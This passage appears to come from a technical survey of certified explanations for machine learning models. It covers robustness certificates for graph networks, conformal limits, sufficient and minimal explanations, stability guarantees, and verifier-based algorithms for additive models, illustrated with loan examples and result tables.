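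Changing one edge can remove at most one vote from an edge in the explanation and add at most one to an edge that could replace it, so the lead shrinks by at most two. If the weakest edge in the explanation has 41 votes and the strongest possible replacement has 30, the explanation stays the same after any five changes, because the lead is still at least one vote. XGNNCert applies a similar test to the votes for each class, and the smaller of the two limits on the number of changes applies to the prediction and explanation together. The guarantee can also cover only part of the explanation. On one synthetic dataset, the guarantee that at least two of five explanatory edges would remain held for an average of 6.2 arbitrary changes.

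The table shows the effect of voting with 70 subgraphs without an attack, then the share of explanatory edges that changed when a known attack altered two edges. The last two datasets contain real molecules. V-InfoR is an earlier defence without guarantees.

| Dataset | Prediction accuracy, before → after voting | Explanation accuracy, before → after voting | Edges changed by attack, V-InfoR | Edges changed by attack, XGNNCert |
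|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG+House | 92.0% → 90.5% | 74.0% → 72.5% | 48.4% | 7.4% |
| SG+Diamond | 96.5% → 93.5% | 74.5% → 72.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| SG+Wheel | 91.5% → 90.0% | 62.9% → 57.1% | 65.4% | 4.2% |
| Benzene | 75.8% → 72.3% | 55.2% → 46.8% | 83.8% | 1.4% |
| FC | 71.1% → 69.2% | 53.1% → 37.3% | 63.2% | 1.4% |

Li and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small, and it is for the predictions, but on the FC molecules the explanations contained far fewer of the correct edges. XGNNCert also has to run the explanation method once per subgraph, although the runs can be done in parallel. Because the groups depend on how the nodes are numbered, renumbering the same molecule can change its explanation. Li and colleagues found that performance stayed fairly stable under renumbering, but the certificate does not cover renumbering.

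XGNNCert was tested with three explanation methods. Two are post-hoc, and the third, GSAT, was originally a graph network that learns the importance of its own edges. The certificate covers the combined vote, so even with GSAT, the certified explanation is not the one the original network would give for the whole graph.

### Limits inferred from earlier inputs

*Conformal prediction* uses a sample of earlier cases to set a limit that a new case will probably stay within. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, August 2026) proposed applying it to explanations. For each earlier input, the method samples nearby inputs, divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input for each one, and records a value from the upper end of these ratios.

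Suppose a developer has recorded 99 values. If the new input comes from the same source as the earlier ones, its value is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no greater than the 90th smallest recorded value. This guarantee assumes that the inputs are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, but it assumes nothing about the network. If the mix of inputs changes by a limited and known amount, the developer can reweight the earlier values. If the change is larger or unknown, the guarantee no longer holds, and Shakhovska and colleagues recommend that the system decline to answer.

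This guarantee is much weaker than an interval bound because it covers most new inputs rather than all of them, and it limits the ratios for sampled neighbours rather than for the worst one. For the earlier model, whose relevance score is constant except for a spike covering 0.05% of the range, nearly all the sampled ratios would be 0, so the conformal limit would almost certainly be 0 as well. That limit is valid because at least 90% of new inputs would stay within it, but an attacker would choose an input beside the spike, where the true ratio is 2,000.

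Shakhovska and colleagues say they applied the method to a deep network, but the graph they cite shows how scarce data and wrong labels jointly affect prediction errors. They report no conformal bound on the ratio. They measure stability by comparing a model's overall pattern of feature importance with that of a reference model. The score is 0 when the patterns match, and a model passes if it scores 0.20 or less. For a linear classifier of Telegram messages, an interpretable model, the score rose from 0.13 with 4,000 training examples to 0.33 with 300. The score measures consistency between trained models and does not bound how an explanation responds to nearby inputs.

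Shakhovska and colleagues tested the same measure against a backdoor, which they planted by adding a rare phrase to some of the training messages. As the attack grew stronger, its success rate rose from 28% to 88%, and the stability score rose from 0.10 to 0.18. Accuracy on similarly altered messages improved, so the score was a better sign of the attack than accuracy was. But the score stayed below the limit of 0.20, so even the most heavily compromised model would have passed.

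The paper's main theorem explains why tests of predictions can miss such an attack. If two linear models differ only in the weight on a feature that is always 0 in the test data, they make identical predictions on those data, so no test of those predictions can tell them apart. In one simulation, the altered model gave this feature a weight of 8, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 41% once the feature became active.

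The theorem compares the models' weights, but a user who sees only contributions would not notice the difference either, because 8 × 0 is 0. A conformal limit on the contributions would also fail to detect it if the sampled neighbours came from the same data. An interval bound would reveal it if the perturbation set lets the feature vary. For example, if the feature can range from 0 to 1, its contribution can range from 0 to 8 in the altered model but is always 0 in the original.

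## When is an explanation enough to guarantee the prediction?

A lender could prove that a refusal letter will name debt and credit history for every application in a perturbation set, but this would not prove that the two reasons are sufficient for the refusal. For that, the lender would need a separate proof that no allowed change to the other features can alter the prediction.

### Sufficient and minimal explanations

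Let *f* be a classifier, *x* an input and *S* a set of features. *S* is a *sufficient explanation* over the whole input space if

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ that agrees with *x* on all features in *S*

Logicians also call this an *abductive explanation*. A weaker version considers only inputs *x*′ in a ball, meaning within a distance ε of *x*. The first loan applicant has a total of +0.9. If income and inquiries can each lower it by at most 0.4 within the ball, the total stays at +0.1 or more, so debt and credit history are sufficient there, though not over the whole input space.

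A smaller ball allows shorter explanations. If no change within ε can alter the prediction, even the empty set is sufficient. A very short explanation over a ball may therefore show only that the model is robust near that input, not which features matter.

Adding features to a sufficient explanation leaves it sufficient, so the full list of features is sufficient for every prediction. To exclude needlessly long lists, researchers require explanations to be minimal in one of two senses. An explanation is *subset-minimal* if removing any feature makes it insufficient, and *cardinally-minimal* if no sufficient explanation has fewer features.

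Suppose another lender refuses anyone who has a recent default, or who has both high debt and a short credit history. An applicant with all three problems has two subset-minimal explanations, {default} and {debt, history}, but only {default} is cardinally-minimal.

Cardinally-minimal explanations are very hard to find. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that, for ReLU networks and a ball, the task belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe are harder than NP-complete ones. Finding an explanation guaranteed to be within a factor of nearly √*n* of the smallest size, where *n* is the number of features, is just as hard. These are worst-case results, but they explain why most methods aim only for subset-minimality.

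### Deleting one feature at a time

A greedy algorithm can find a subset-minimal explanation with one query to a verifier per feature. It starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. After each change, the verifier checks whether the prediction stays the same for every allowed value of all the free features. If the verifier proves that it does, the feature stays free. Otherwise, the algorithm fixes it again.

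The algorithm needs to try freeing each feature only once. If freeing a feature allows an input that changes the prediction, freeing it later, when more features are free, would allow that input too.

The result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries to free features. For the applicant with three problems, an algorithm that tries debt first can free it, because the default still guarantees refusal. It then has to keep the default, frees credit history, and returns {default}. If it tries the default first, it can free the default and returns {debt, history}. Both explanations are correct, but a reader who sees only one can't tell from it that the other exists.

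*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) gives an example from a published tree that classifies tic-tac-toe boards. For a board with an X in all four corners but not in the middle, the two left corners are enough to guarantee the prediction, and so are the two right corners, so the same prediction has two explanations with no square in common.

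The guarantee of minimality also requires a verifier that settles every query. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* gives an example of a small network with nine features. The verifier proves that the first five can vary together, finds a counterexample for the sixth, and runs out of time on the seventh. The standard algorithm keeps the seventh feature fixed to be safe. It then frees the eighth, keeps the ninth fixed after another timeout, and returns features 6, 7 and 9. These are certainly sufficient, but 7 and 9 may be unnecessary.

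The paper's alternative labels the seventh feature "unknown" and lets it vary in later queries. This makes counterexamples easier to find, and the verifier finds one for each of the last two features. The result has four features instead of three, but the user can see that features 6, 8 and 9 led to counterexamples and that the verifier could not decide feature 7. For one MNIST digit and a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, the standard explanation covered much of the image, while the pixels with counterexamples formed a small, readable part of it.

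### Unneeded conditions in decision trees

A path in a decision tree is always sufficient, because any input that meets all its conditions reaches the same leaf. But it may not be minimal, because some of its conditions may be unnecessary. Let *x*₁ stand for high debt, *x*₂ for a recent default and *x*₃ for a short credit history, so that the second lender's rule for refusal is "*x*₂ or (*x*₁ and *x*₃)". If the tree tests *x*₁ first, an applicant with low debt and a recent default follows the path *x*₁ = 0, *x*₂ = 1. This path includes low debt, although the default alone guarantees refusal.

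Testing the default first only moves the redundant test to another path. The path for someone with no default, high debt and a short history then includes the absence of a default, which makes no difference to the prediction. Every tree for this rule has at least one path with a redundant test. Izza and colleagues give the extreme case of a rule that predicts yes if any of *m* features is present. Any tree for it has a path with *m* tests on which the last feature alone guarantees the prediction.

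For trees, removing the unneeded features takes only polynomial time. One method compares the applicant's path with every path that ends in a different prediction and notes which features conflict. In the example, two paths end in approval:

| Path to approval | Conflicts with the path "low debt, recent default" |
|---|---|
| Low debt, no default | default |
| High debt, no default, long history | debt, default |

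A sufficient explanation must include at least one conflicting feature from each row, to keep the applicant off every path to approval. The algorithm drops features one by one as long as the remaining ones still meet this requirement, which here leaves only the default. The result applies to everyone who follows the path, because it uses the path's conditions (such as "aged 25 or under") instead of one person's exact values. Finding a sufficient explanation with the fewest possible features is NP-hard even for trees.

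Izza and colleagues used a commercial tool designed to learn interpretable trees and found that an average of 32.1% of paths contained an unneeded feature. With an older tree learner, the average was 46.9%. All 24 example trees they took from textbooks and other publications had at least one such path.

Even trees optimised to be small can contain paths with unneeded features. In four published trees from optimal sparse tree learners, 55% to 75% of the paths contained an unneeded feature, and one tic-tac-toe path tested five squares when two were enough. These learners minimise a combination of errors and leaves for the whole tree, which does not guarantee that each path is minimal. In a much deeper tree for thyroid disease, a path of length 40 shrank to five or six features, although such paths can test the same feature several times. Removing the unneeded features from an entire tree took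 0.06 seconds on average with the commercial tool, compared with 70 seconds to train the tree.

Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. The paths are still faithful, since the tree does test debt before it reaches the default. The reduced path keeps only what was enough for the refusal, so a reader who wants to know everything the tree checked needs the full path.

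### Revealing more features

For large neural networks, some researchers replace sufficiency with a property that is easier to guarantee. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong hide every feature outside the explanation by setting it to zero, then test whether revealing some of them changes the prediction. An explanation is *incrementally stable* with radius *r* if revealing any *r* or fewer of the hidden features leaves the prediction unchanged. "Stable" here describes the prediction, whereas elsewhere it means that the explanation changes little.

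Even with an unlimited radius, this is weaker than sufficiency, because each hidden feature can take only its true value or zero. Suppose a hidden feature contributes nothing to the first applicant's total. Debt and credit history alone then give +1.0. Revealing inquiries changes the total to +1.3, revealing income changes it to +0.6, and revealing both changes it to +0.9. The lender refuses the loan in all four cases, so the explanation passes, but an applicant with the same debt and credit history and a higher income could still get the loan.

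Checking every combination of hidden features is impossible for large inputs, so Xue and colleagues change the classifier. *Multiplicative smoothing* averages its class scores over copies of the input in which each feature stays visible with probability λ. Revealing one more feature affects only the copies that keep it, a fraction λ of the total, so no class score can change by more than λ. If the two highest scores are *g*_A and *g*_B, the certified radius is

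*r* = (*g*_A − *g*_B) / (2λ)

With scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and λ = 1/8, the bound is 3.2, so the prediction stays the same when any three features are revealed. The method chooses the visible features in a structured way that lets it compute the average exactly from 64 copies, so the certificate has no statistical error.

The scores differ by at most 1, so the radius cannot exceed 1/(2λ). A radius of two features therefore requires λ to be at most 1/4, which hides at least three quarters of the input on average. Accuracy falls as λ decreases, and it fell more for a convolutional network than for transformers. The certificates also seem conservative. On images divided into 64 patches, attacks that could alter up to half of the patches often failed to change the prediction, although a better attack might have succeeded.

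Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, avoid the need for smoothing by asking how often the prediction survives. Their *stability rate* τᵣ is the probability that the prediction stays the same when someone reveals a randomly chosen set of up to *r* hidden features, with every such set equally likely. They call this *soft stability*, and estimate the rate by trying *N* random sets. The sample size follows the formula that Donnelly and colleagues used for resamples, with error *t* and confidence 1 − δ:

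*N* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2*t*²)

For an error of 0.1 and 90% confidence, this takes 150 samples, regardless of the size of the model or the number of features.

A second result is that if *N* ≥ ln(δ)/ln(1 − *t*) samples all leave the prediction unchanged, then with confidence 1 − δ at most a fraction *t* of the sets can change it. With the same numbers as before, 22 samples are enough. Jin and colleagues call this certifying "hard" stability, but it does not prove that the prediction always stays the same. In their image tests, the explanation contained 49 of 196 patches, which leaves 10,879 ways to reveal up to two more. After 22 successful trials, as many as 1,087 of these could still change the prediction.

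A high stability rate can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose revealing one patch always changes the prediction. That patch appears in only 147 of the 10,879 sets, so the stability rate is still 98.6%.

Jin and colleagues tested five ways of choosing the explanation, including a random baseline, on image and language models. For images, LIME and SHAP gave higher stability rates than gradient-based methods, but the differences were less clear for text. The guarantees remained informative even when 100 patches could be revealed. This is far beyond the limit of multiplicative smoothing, though the guarantees certify a weaker property than multiplicative smoothing does. Mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy.

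### Training a network to give sufficient explanations

All these methods start with a trained model. Bassan and colleagues instead train a network to produce a sufficient explanation along with each prediction. A second output gives every feature a score between 0 and 1, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, the network processes each input twice, the second time with the values of all other features replaced. The training loss is

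prediction error + λ · (error in reproducing the first prediction) + ξ · (sum of the feature scores)

The second term encourages sufficiency, and the third encourages short explanations. The replacement values determine which kind of sufficiency the network learns. They can be random values, a fixed baseline such as black pixels, or the most damaging values that projected gradient descent can find within a ball.

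The table shows results for the last kind, with changes of up to 0.12 per pixel value. Each pair of figures gives the average share of the input included in the explanation, then the share of explanations that stayed sufficient under attack. SIS, like Anchors, is a post-hoc method that searches for small sufficient sets.

| Dataset | Network trained for sufficiency | Anchors | SIS | Change in accuracy from the training |
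|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4%, 99.3% | 9.0%, 97.5% | 2.4%, 98.1% | +0.15 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.0%, 90.4% | 20.9%, 86.5% | 0.9%, 84.6% | −1.96 points |
| ImageNet | 0.5%, 80.9% | 20.3%, 88.9% | 0.2%, 77.3% | −4.7 points |

The trained network produces its explanation almost instantly, while the post-hoc methods took two minutes or more per ImageNet picture. However, training it takes at least twice as much computation.

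These percentages come from attacks, so they are not certificates. They may also reflect the network more than its explanations. Training against attacks on nearly all the pixels is close to ordinary adversarial training, and if a network resists every change in the ball, any set of pixels is sufficient. Anchors and SIS explained ordinary networks without this training. Testing random sets of 11 pixels (1.4% of an MNIST image) on the trained network would show how much the choice of pixels matters.

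Whether an explanation is sufficient depends heavily on the values that replace the other features. On MNIST, Anchors' explanations stayed sufficient 97.5% of the time under small attacks and 91.1% with random values, but only 16.1% when all the other pixels turned black. For film reviews, the trained network needed 29% of the words when a mask token replaced the rest, and 50% when random words did. A claim that an explanation is sufficient therefore means little unless it states which values the other features may take.

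### Graph networks that select a subgraph

Self-explainable graph networks have a similar aim. One part of the network selects a subgraph, and another part predicts the class from that subgraph alone. GSAT, one of the methods used to test the voting certificates for graphs, works this way. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) proved that for several popular networks, including GSAT, the training loss is lowest when the explanation is the smallest subgraph that gives the right prediction by itself, which they call a *trivial explanation*. The proof assumes that the network has perfect accuracy and either keeps or drops each edge completely.

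Such a subgraph may not be sufficient, because restoring other parts of the graph can change the prediction. For example, a classifier might check whether every node has an edge. In a triangle, a single edge with its two nodes passes the check, so it is a trivial explanation. Adding the third node without its edges makes the check fail. A sufficient explanation needs two edges, which together reach all three nodes.

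A classifier that checks only whether the graph contains any edge would also give a single edge as its trivial explanation, and for that classifier the edge is sufficient. The user therefore sees the same explanation from two classifiers that follow different rules. Azzolin and colleagues proved that trivial explanations are always minimal and sufficient when the classifier checks whether a pattern, such as a particular group of atoms, exists somewhere in the graph. This guarantee does not extend to rules about the whole graph.

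Requiring sufficiency for every rule would not necessarily help the user, since a sufficient explanation for "every node has an edge" grows with the graph. Azzolin and colleagues add a simple linear model to handle properties such as the number of red nodes, and leave patterns to the graph network. On a task that required both a cycle and at least two red nodes, the combined models reached 100% accuracy, compared with 95% and 99% for the two graph networks alone. The linear part learned to respond to two or more red nodes, so the subgraph only had to contain the cycle.

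### Sufficiency and stability are independent

A minimal sufficient explanation can change completely between two nearly identical inputs. Suppose a third lender refuses anyone whose debt exceeds 40% of income or whose credit history is shorter than 25 months.

| | Debt | Credit history | Decision | Only minimal sufficient explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 40.1% | 25 months | Refused | debt |
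| Applicant B | 39.9% | 24 months | Refused | credit history |

Each applicant has only one minimal explanation, so a different order of deletion would not make the two explanations agree. They differ because the rule refuses these applicants for different reasons, and a verifier could certify both explanations.

An explanation can also be stable without guaranteeing the prediction. The first lender's letter lists debt and credit history whether the applicant's credit history is 23 or 24 months long, so it is stable over that range, but those two features do not guarantee a refusal at either length.

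An explanation can sometimes be made more stable by giving up minimality. The set {debt, credit history} is sufficient for both applicants A and B, so the third lender could give both the same two features. Each explanation would then include a feature that was not needed for the refusal and was on the acceptable side of the lender's limit.

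## Can guaranteed explanations be computed for additive models?

The smallest sufficient explanation is extremely hard to find for neural networks in general. In an additive model, each feature affects the output only through its own curve, so a program can bound the worst effect of each feature separately and add up the results.

### Adding up the worst drops

Suppose a model predicts "yes" when its total is at least zero. Call the distance from the total down to zero the *margin*, and the furthest that a feature's contribution can fall within the perturbation set its *worst drop*. A set of fixed features is sufficient exactly when

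sum of the worst drops of the free features ≤ margin

For a "no", the same rule applies to the furthest rises.

Suppose the margin is 1.0 and four features have worst drops of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The last three drops add up to 0.9, so those three features can all vary at once without changing the prediction, and the first feature alone is a sufficient explanation. The empty set is not sufficient, because all four features together could lower the total by 1.6.

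Greedy deletion can miss this answer. If it tries the 0.7 feature first and the 0.1 feature second, it frees both and uses 0.8 of the margin. It must then keep the other two features, although one feature would be enough. The resulting explanation is subset-minimal but not cardinally minimal.

The first loan applicant was refused by a margin of 0.9. Over the whole input space, changing a single feature can reduce that margin by at most 1.7 for debt, 1.6 for credit history, 1.1 for income and 0.5 for inquiries. Only inquiries can vary freely without overturning the refusal, so the sufficient set of debt, credit history and income is also the smallest one.

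The rule assumes that each feature has its own range and can reach its worst value regardless of the other features' values. If the perturbation set limits the Euclidean distance instead, a large change in one feature leaves less room for changes in the rest, so the sum overstates the worst case.

### When the worst drop is hard to find

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that the difficulty of finding a curve's lowest point depends on the curve and its inputs. If a feature has a short list of possible values, a program can check them all. If the curve is a cubic spline, made of joined polynomial pieces, the program can calculate the lowest point directly. In both cases, the time needed to find a smallest sufficient explanation grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

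Neural additive models with continuous inputs are harder. Even checking whether a given set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Each feature's curve has only one input but can still be very complicated. According to *Neural Network Approximation* (2020), the number of bends in the output of a one-input ReLU network can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

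*Additive Models Explained* also lists explainable boosting machines with continuous inputs among the hard cases. This matters little in practice, because a program can read the lowest value from the lookup table of a standard boosting machine.

The paper suggests converting continuous inputs into a list of values to make the problem easy. The guarantee then covers only those values. That is enough for a credit history recorded in whole months, but a neural curve that accepts any number could still dip between two listed values.

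Some questions stay hard even with short lists of values, such as whether a feature can change any applicant's decision. For inquiries, a lender would have to know whether some combination of the other features' contributions brings the total close enough to the threshold for inquiries to change the decision. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Bounding, sorting and searching

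*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that calculates the worst drops only as precisely as is needed to rank them.

The first stage works on each feature's small network separately. A verifier gives a rough range for the lowest value of the network's curve, and the program repeatedly halves this range. At each step, the verifier tries to prove that the curve never falls below the midpoint of the range. A proof rules out the lower half of the range, and a counterexample rules out the upper half. The stage ends when the ranges for the worst drop no longer overlap between any two features.

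In the example, the program might stop once it has computed each worst drop to within 0.05. The ranges are then 0.65 to 0.75, 0.45 to 0.55, 0.25 to 0.35 and 0.05 to 0.15, so the order is certain. But the last three drops could add up to between 0.75 and 1.05, and the margin is 1.0, so the ranking shows which features to free first but not how many to free.

The second stage finds how many features the explanation needs by querying the verifier about the whole model. Replacing a fixed feature with one that has a larger worst drop never makes a sufficient set insufficient. If any explanation with *k* features works, then the *k* features with the largest worst drops work too, so the program has to test only one set of each size. Adding features also preserves sufficiency, so a binary search finds the smallest size that works. With 20 features, this takes about five queries, compared with 20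 for greedy deletion.

### How it compares with greedy deletion

Bassan and colleagues tested the algorithm on models that classify tumours (Breast Cancer, 30 features), predict loan repayment (CREDIT, 20 features) and assess applicants for home-equity credit (FICO HELOC, 23 features). They compared it with greedy deletion, both in the order the features are listed and in an order based on how sensitive the output is to each feature. The table gives the average explanation size, in features, and time.

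| Method | Breast Cancer | CREDIT | FICO HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| New algorithm | 4.0 features, 36 s | 3.8 features, 133 s | 5.6 features, 318 s |
| Greedy, listed order | 16.6 features, 635 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 15.6 features, 146 s |
| Greedy, sensitivity order | 16.3 features, 637 s | 3.8 features, 408 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The new algorithm gave the shortest explanations on all three datasets, though on CREDIT the sensitivity order gave explanations at most a tenth of a feature longer. Bassan and colleagues describe the gains in speed as substantial too, but on FICO HELOC the new algorithm was the slowest of the three methods. It needs fewer queries, but some queries take much longer than others.

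Timeouts may explain part of the difference in size. Each run had a limit of 600 seconds, and both average greedy runtimes for Breast Cancer are above it, so many of those runs probably stopped before trying to free every feature. The averages also leave out trivial cases, such as inputs whose explanation contains every feature.

### What sampling missed

People usually interpret a neural additive model by plotting its curves from sampled points. To test whether samples are good enough, Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, then used the verifier to check the resulting explanations.

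| | CREDIT | FICO HELOC |
|---|---|---|
| Average size, with verifier | 3.76 | 5.59 |
| Average size, with samples | 2.67 | 3.04 |
| Average time, with samples | 5.1 s | 6.9 s |
| Sampled explanations confirmed as sufficient | 31.37% | 25.49% |

The unconfirmed explanations may include a few that the verifier could not settle. But the sampled explanations were shorter on average than the smallest sufficient ones, so many of them must not have been sufficient.

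Explanations computed from samples tend to be too short because the samples can miss the lowest point of a curve but can never go below it. Suppose the 0.7 drop in the earlier example comes from a narrow dip, and the largest drop among the samples is only 0.05. The four drops then seem to add up to 0.95, which is less than the margin, so the program would report that no feature needs to be fixed.

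The failure rate may also depend on how the samples were used. For queries about the whole model, 1,000 points cannot cover the combinations of 20 features, and the paper does not explain how the points were chosen. Adding up the lowest sampled value of each curve would avoid this problem and might produce fewer wrong explanations, but it still could not certify that an explanation is correct.

### Logarithmic or linear?

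Bassan and colleagues say their algorithm needs a logarithmic number of queries, whereas a later paper by an overlapping group calls the same result linear. Both descriptions are correct because they refer to different quantities.

The number of queries in the second stage's binary search grows with the logarithm of the number of features. The first stage needs about log₂(*W*/ξ) halvings to shrink a range of width *W* below the gap ξ between neighbouring worst drops. With one processor per feature, all the features are handled in parallel, so the waiting time is also logarithmic, but each round can still take one query per feature. With 20 features, a starting width of 1 and a gap of 10⁻⁸, about the smallest that the experiments required, the first stage takes 27 rounds and up to 540 queries.

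The linear figure describes the worst case, which can arise when two worst drops are almost equal. The program may then have to keep halving until it has determined every binary digit of the lowest values. Bassan and colleagues prove that the number of digits is at most proportional to the size of the model, measured in the bits needed to store its weights. They also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs a number of queries at least logarithmic in that size.

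In practice, near-ties slowed sorting only modestly. In a test with two almost identical networks, each tenfold reduction in the gap added about five seconds to the sorting time, which reached 37 seconds at a gap of 10⁻⁷. The verifier's counterexamples help reduce the number of queries, because they often lie close to the lowest point of the curve. With this shortcut and one other, three queries per feature were often enough.

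### Why interactions make the problem hard

A model without interactions cannot represent a rule such as "high debt matters more when there are many inquiries". Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, study neural additive models that allow such rules:

*F*(*x*) = *b* + Σ *f*_T(*x*_T)

Each term *f*_T is a network that depends on a group of features *T*, and the *order* of the model is the size of the largest group. Allowing pairs of features raised accuracy from 86.2% to 88.9% on Californian house prices and from 66.5% to 67.4% on COMPAS, but made no difference on a heart disease dataset.

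Interactions break the ranking because a feature no longer has a single worst drop. The lender's model adds one point only when an applicant has both high debt and many inquiries. For an applicant with both, freeing either feature can lower the score by one point, and freeing both can lower it by at most one point. The benefit of fixing one feature therefore depends on which others are fixed.

Refaeli and colleagues prove that finding a smallest sufficient explanation can then be as hard as it is for an unrestricted neural network. A program must search for a small set of features that keeps the prediction the same for every value of the other features. A verifier can check whether one given set does this. Without interactions, the ranking determines which set to check. With interactions, the program may have to try exponentially many sets, and under standard assumptions no method can always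 succeed with only polynomially many verifier queries.

The proof turns a logical rule into a model. For the second lender's rule, "a recent default, or high debt and a short credit history", the model has one term for each alternative, worth 1 if all its conditions hold and 0 otherwise, and a constant of −0.5. The total is positive exactly when the rule requires a refusal. No term needs more features than the longest alternative has conditions. Finding the shortest guarantee for rules of this kind was already known to be hard, even when the length of every alternative is limited, so it is also hard for these models.

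The theorem shows that the problem is hard at some fixed order, but not that pairs are enough to make it hard. It also does not rule out fast answers for particular models.

### A stricter kind of sufficiency

Refaeli and colleagues define a *strongly sufficient* explanation to recover some of the simplicity of additive models. Such an explanation must guarantee the prediction even if a free feature takes different values in different terms of the model.

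Their example has three binary features, with the input (1, 0, 1). One term depends on features 1 and 2, and the other on features 2 and 3. The explanation fixes features 1 and 3 and leaves feature 2 free.

| Value of feature 2 | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in both terms | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 in both terms | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 in the first term, 1 in the second | −2 | −2 | −4 |

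The total is positive for both possible values of feature 2, so the explanation is sufficient. It is not strongly sufficient, because the impossible combination in the last row makes the total negative. Every strongly sufficient explanation is also sufficient, but the smallest strongly sufficient one may contain more features than sufficiency requires.

In return, the worst drops add up again. For each term, the program bounds the worst drop for every combination of the term's features that could be free, which is three combinations for a pair. An optimisation solver then looks for the smallest set of fixed features that keeps the total drop within the margin, once using the upper bounds on the drops and once using the lower bounds. If both solutions have the same size, the one based on the upper bounds is a smallest strongly sufficient explanation. Otherwise, the program halves the remaining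 ranges and repeats. The number of rounds is at most proportional to the size of the model.

### Models with few interactions

The stricter definition is unnecessary if the interactions fall into small separate groups. Suppose a model has terms for debt and inquiries, for inquiries and income, and for credit history and age. The first two terms share a feature, so the program merges them into one group of three features, and the third term stays separate. No feature belongs to two groups, so no feature can take two values at once, and strong sufficiency is the same as ordinary sufficiency. The algorithm then finds a smallest sufficient explanation.

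The computation required depends on the size of the largest group, because a group of *s* features has 2ˢ − 1 combinations to bound. Refaeli and colleagues tested this on bike-rental data with largest groups of four, five and six features. Accuracy rose from 91.6% to 91.8% and then 93.0%. The method solved essentially every case with largest groups of four and five, but with six it produced a usable explanation within an hour for only 31.8% of cases.

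They also checked whether small feature groups occur without being imposed. On each of two medical datasets, they trained an ordinary network, detected its main interactions and built an additive model from them. The groups had at most four features, and the method explained every test case. The additive models were about three percentage points less accurate than the original networks, and the certificates apply only to the additive models.

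### Results on nine datasets

The main experiments used models with pairs of features and compared both versions of the method with greedy deletion. In each table cell, the first number is for the new method and the second is for whichever greedy order did better. Sizes are percentages of all features.

| Dataset | Size, strong | Seconds, strong | Size, sparse | Seconds, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
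| Adult | 25.7 / 45.2 | 63 / 2,200 | 19.5 / 23.7 | 867 / 1,070 |
| Bike Sharing | 33.5 / 36.3 | 61 / 1,137 | 23.5 / 29.1 | 243 / 582 |
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 / 2.7 | 127 / 3,082 | 1.6 / 1.7 | 46 / 166 |
| California Housing | 19.7 / 16.0 | 72 / 18 | 15.7 / 15.8 | 50 / 10 |
| COMPAS | 50.6 / 39.9 | 26 / 1,806 | 19.7 / 23.7 | 40 / 168 |
| Diabetes | 10.2 / 9.8 | 38 / 142 | 8.8 / 9.7 | 69 / 59 |
| German Credit | 64.9 / 73.9 | 137 / 3,550 | 31.3 / 54.8 | 216 / 1,620 |
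| Heart Disease | 29.1 / 27.1 | 131 / 2,766 | 18.9 / 24.5 | 183 / 921 |
| HELOC | 38.4 / 72.0 | 910 / 3,596 | 21.1 / 55.2 | 710 / 2,991 |

With strong sufficiency, the new method was faster on eight datasets but gave the shortest explanations on only four. In the sparse setting, it gave the shortest explanations on all nine datasets, as the theory predicts, although the difference was tiny on Breast Cancer and California Housing. In this setting, it was slower on California Housing and Diabetes, which have only eight features each.

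Some of the greedy averages are unreliable. On German Credit with strong sufficiency, greedy deletion in the standard order timed out on all but 4 of 200 cases.

Refaeli and colleagues could check every possible feature set for the two datasets with eight features, which let them measure how much larger explanations become under the stricter definition. The smallest ordinary explanations averaged 0.62 features for Diabetes and 1.26 for California Housing, while the smallest strong explanations averaged 0.82 and 1.57. On German Credit, which has 20 features, the exhaustive search did not finish a single case.

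In one example, the model predicted that a patient did not have heart disease. The new method returned five features: chest-pain type, resting heart trace, exercise-induced angina, the slope of one segment of the trace, and thalassaemia status. Greedy deletion returned eight, including four of the same five. Refaeli and colleagues say their result proves that there is no explanation with four or fewer features. But they used strong sufficiency, so the proof rules out only smaller explanations that are strongly sufficient. An ordinary explanation with four features might still exist.

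### Limits of the certificates

All these guarantees depend on a verifier that settles every query, but real verifiers have time limits and round numbers. As in greedy deletion, a timeout mostly puts the explanation's minimality at risk, not its sufficiency. Rounding is more serious when the total is very close to the threshold, because a tiny error could make an insufficient set appear sufficient.

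One result suggests that such problems occur. On California Housing, Refaeli and colleagues ran two methods that should both find the smallest explanation. Both solved all 4,128 cases, so their average explanation sizes should have been identical, but they were 1.26 and 1.17.

The models were also small. Each feature's network in the February experiments had three hidden layers with 64, 64 and 32 units, and no dataset in either paper had more than 30 features. According to both papers, verifiers do not yet scale to the largest current networks. A certificate covers only one trained model, and retraining can change the curves.

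Someone also has to choose how far the free features may vary, and this choice affects the size of the explanation. When Bassan and colleagues increased the radius from 0.1 to 0.5 on normalised inputs, the average explanation grew from 1.8 to 3.8 features on CREDIT and from 2.8 to 5.6 on FICO HELOC. For heart disease, Refaeli and colleagues replaced a radius of 0.1 with the full range of values in the training data, and the average explanation grew from 29% of the features to 61%.

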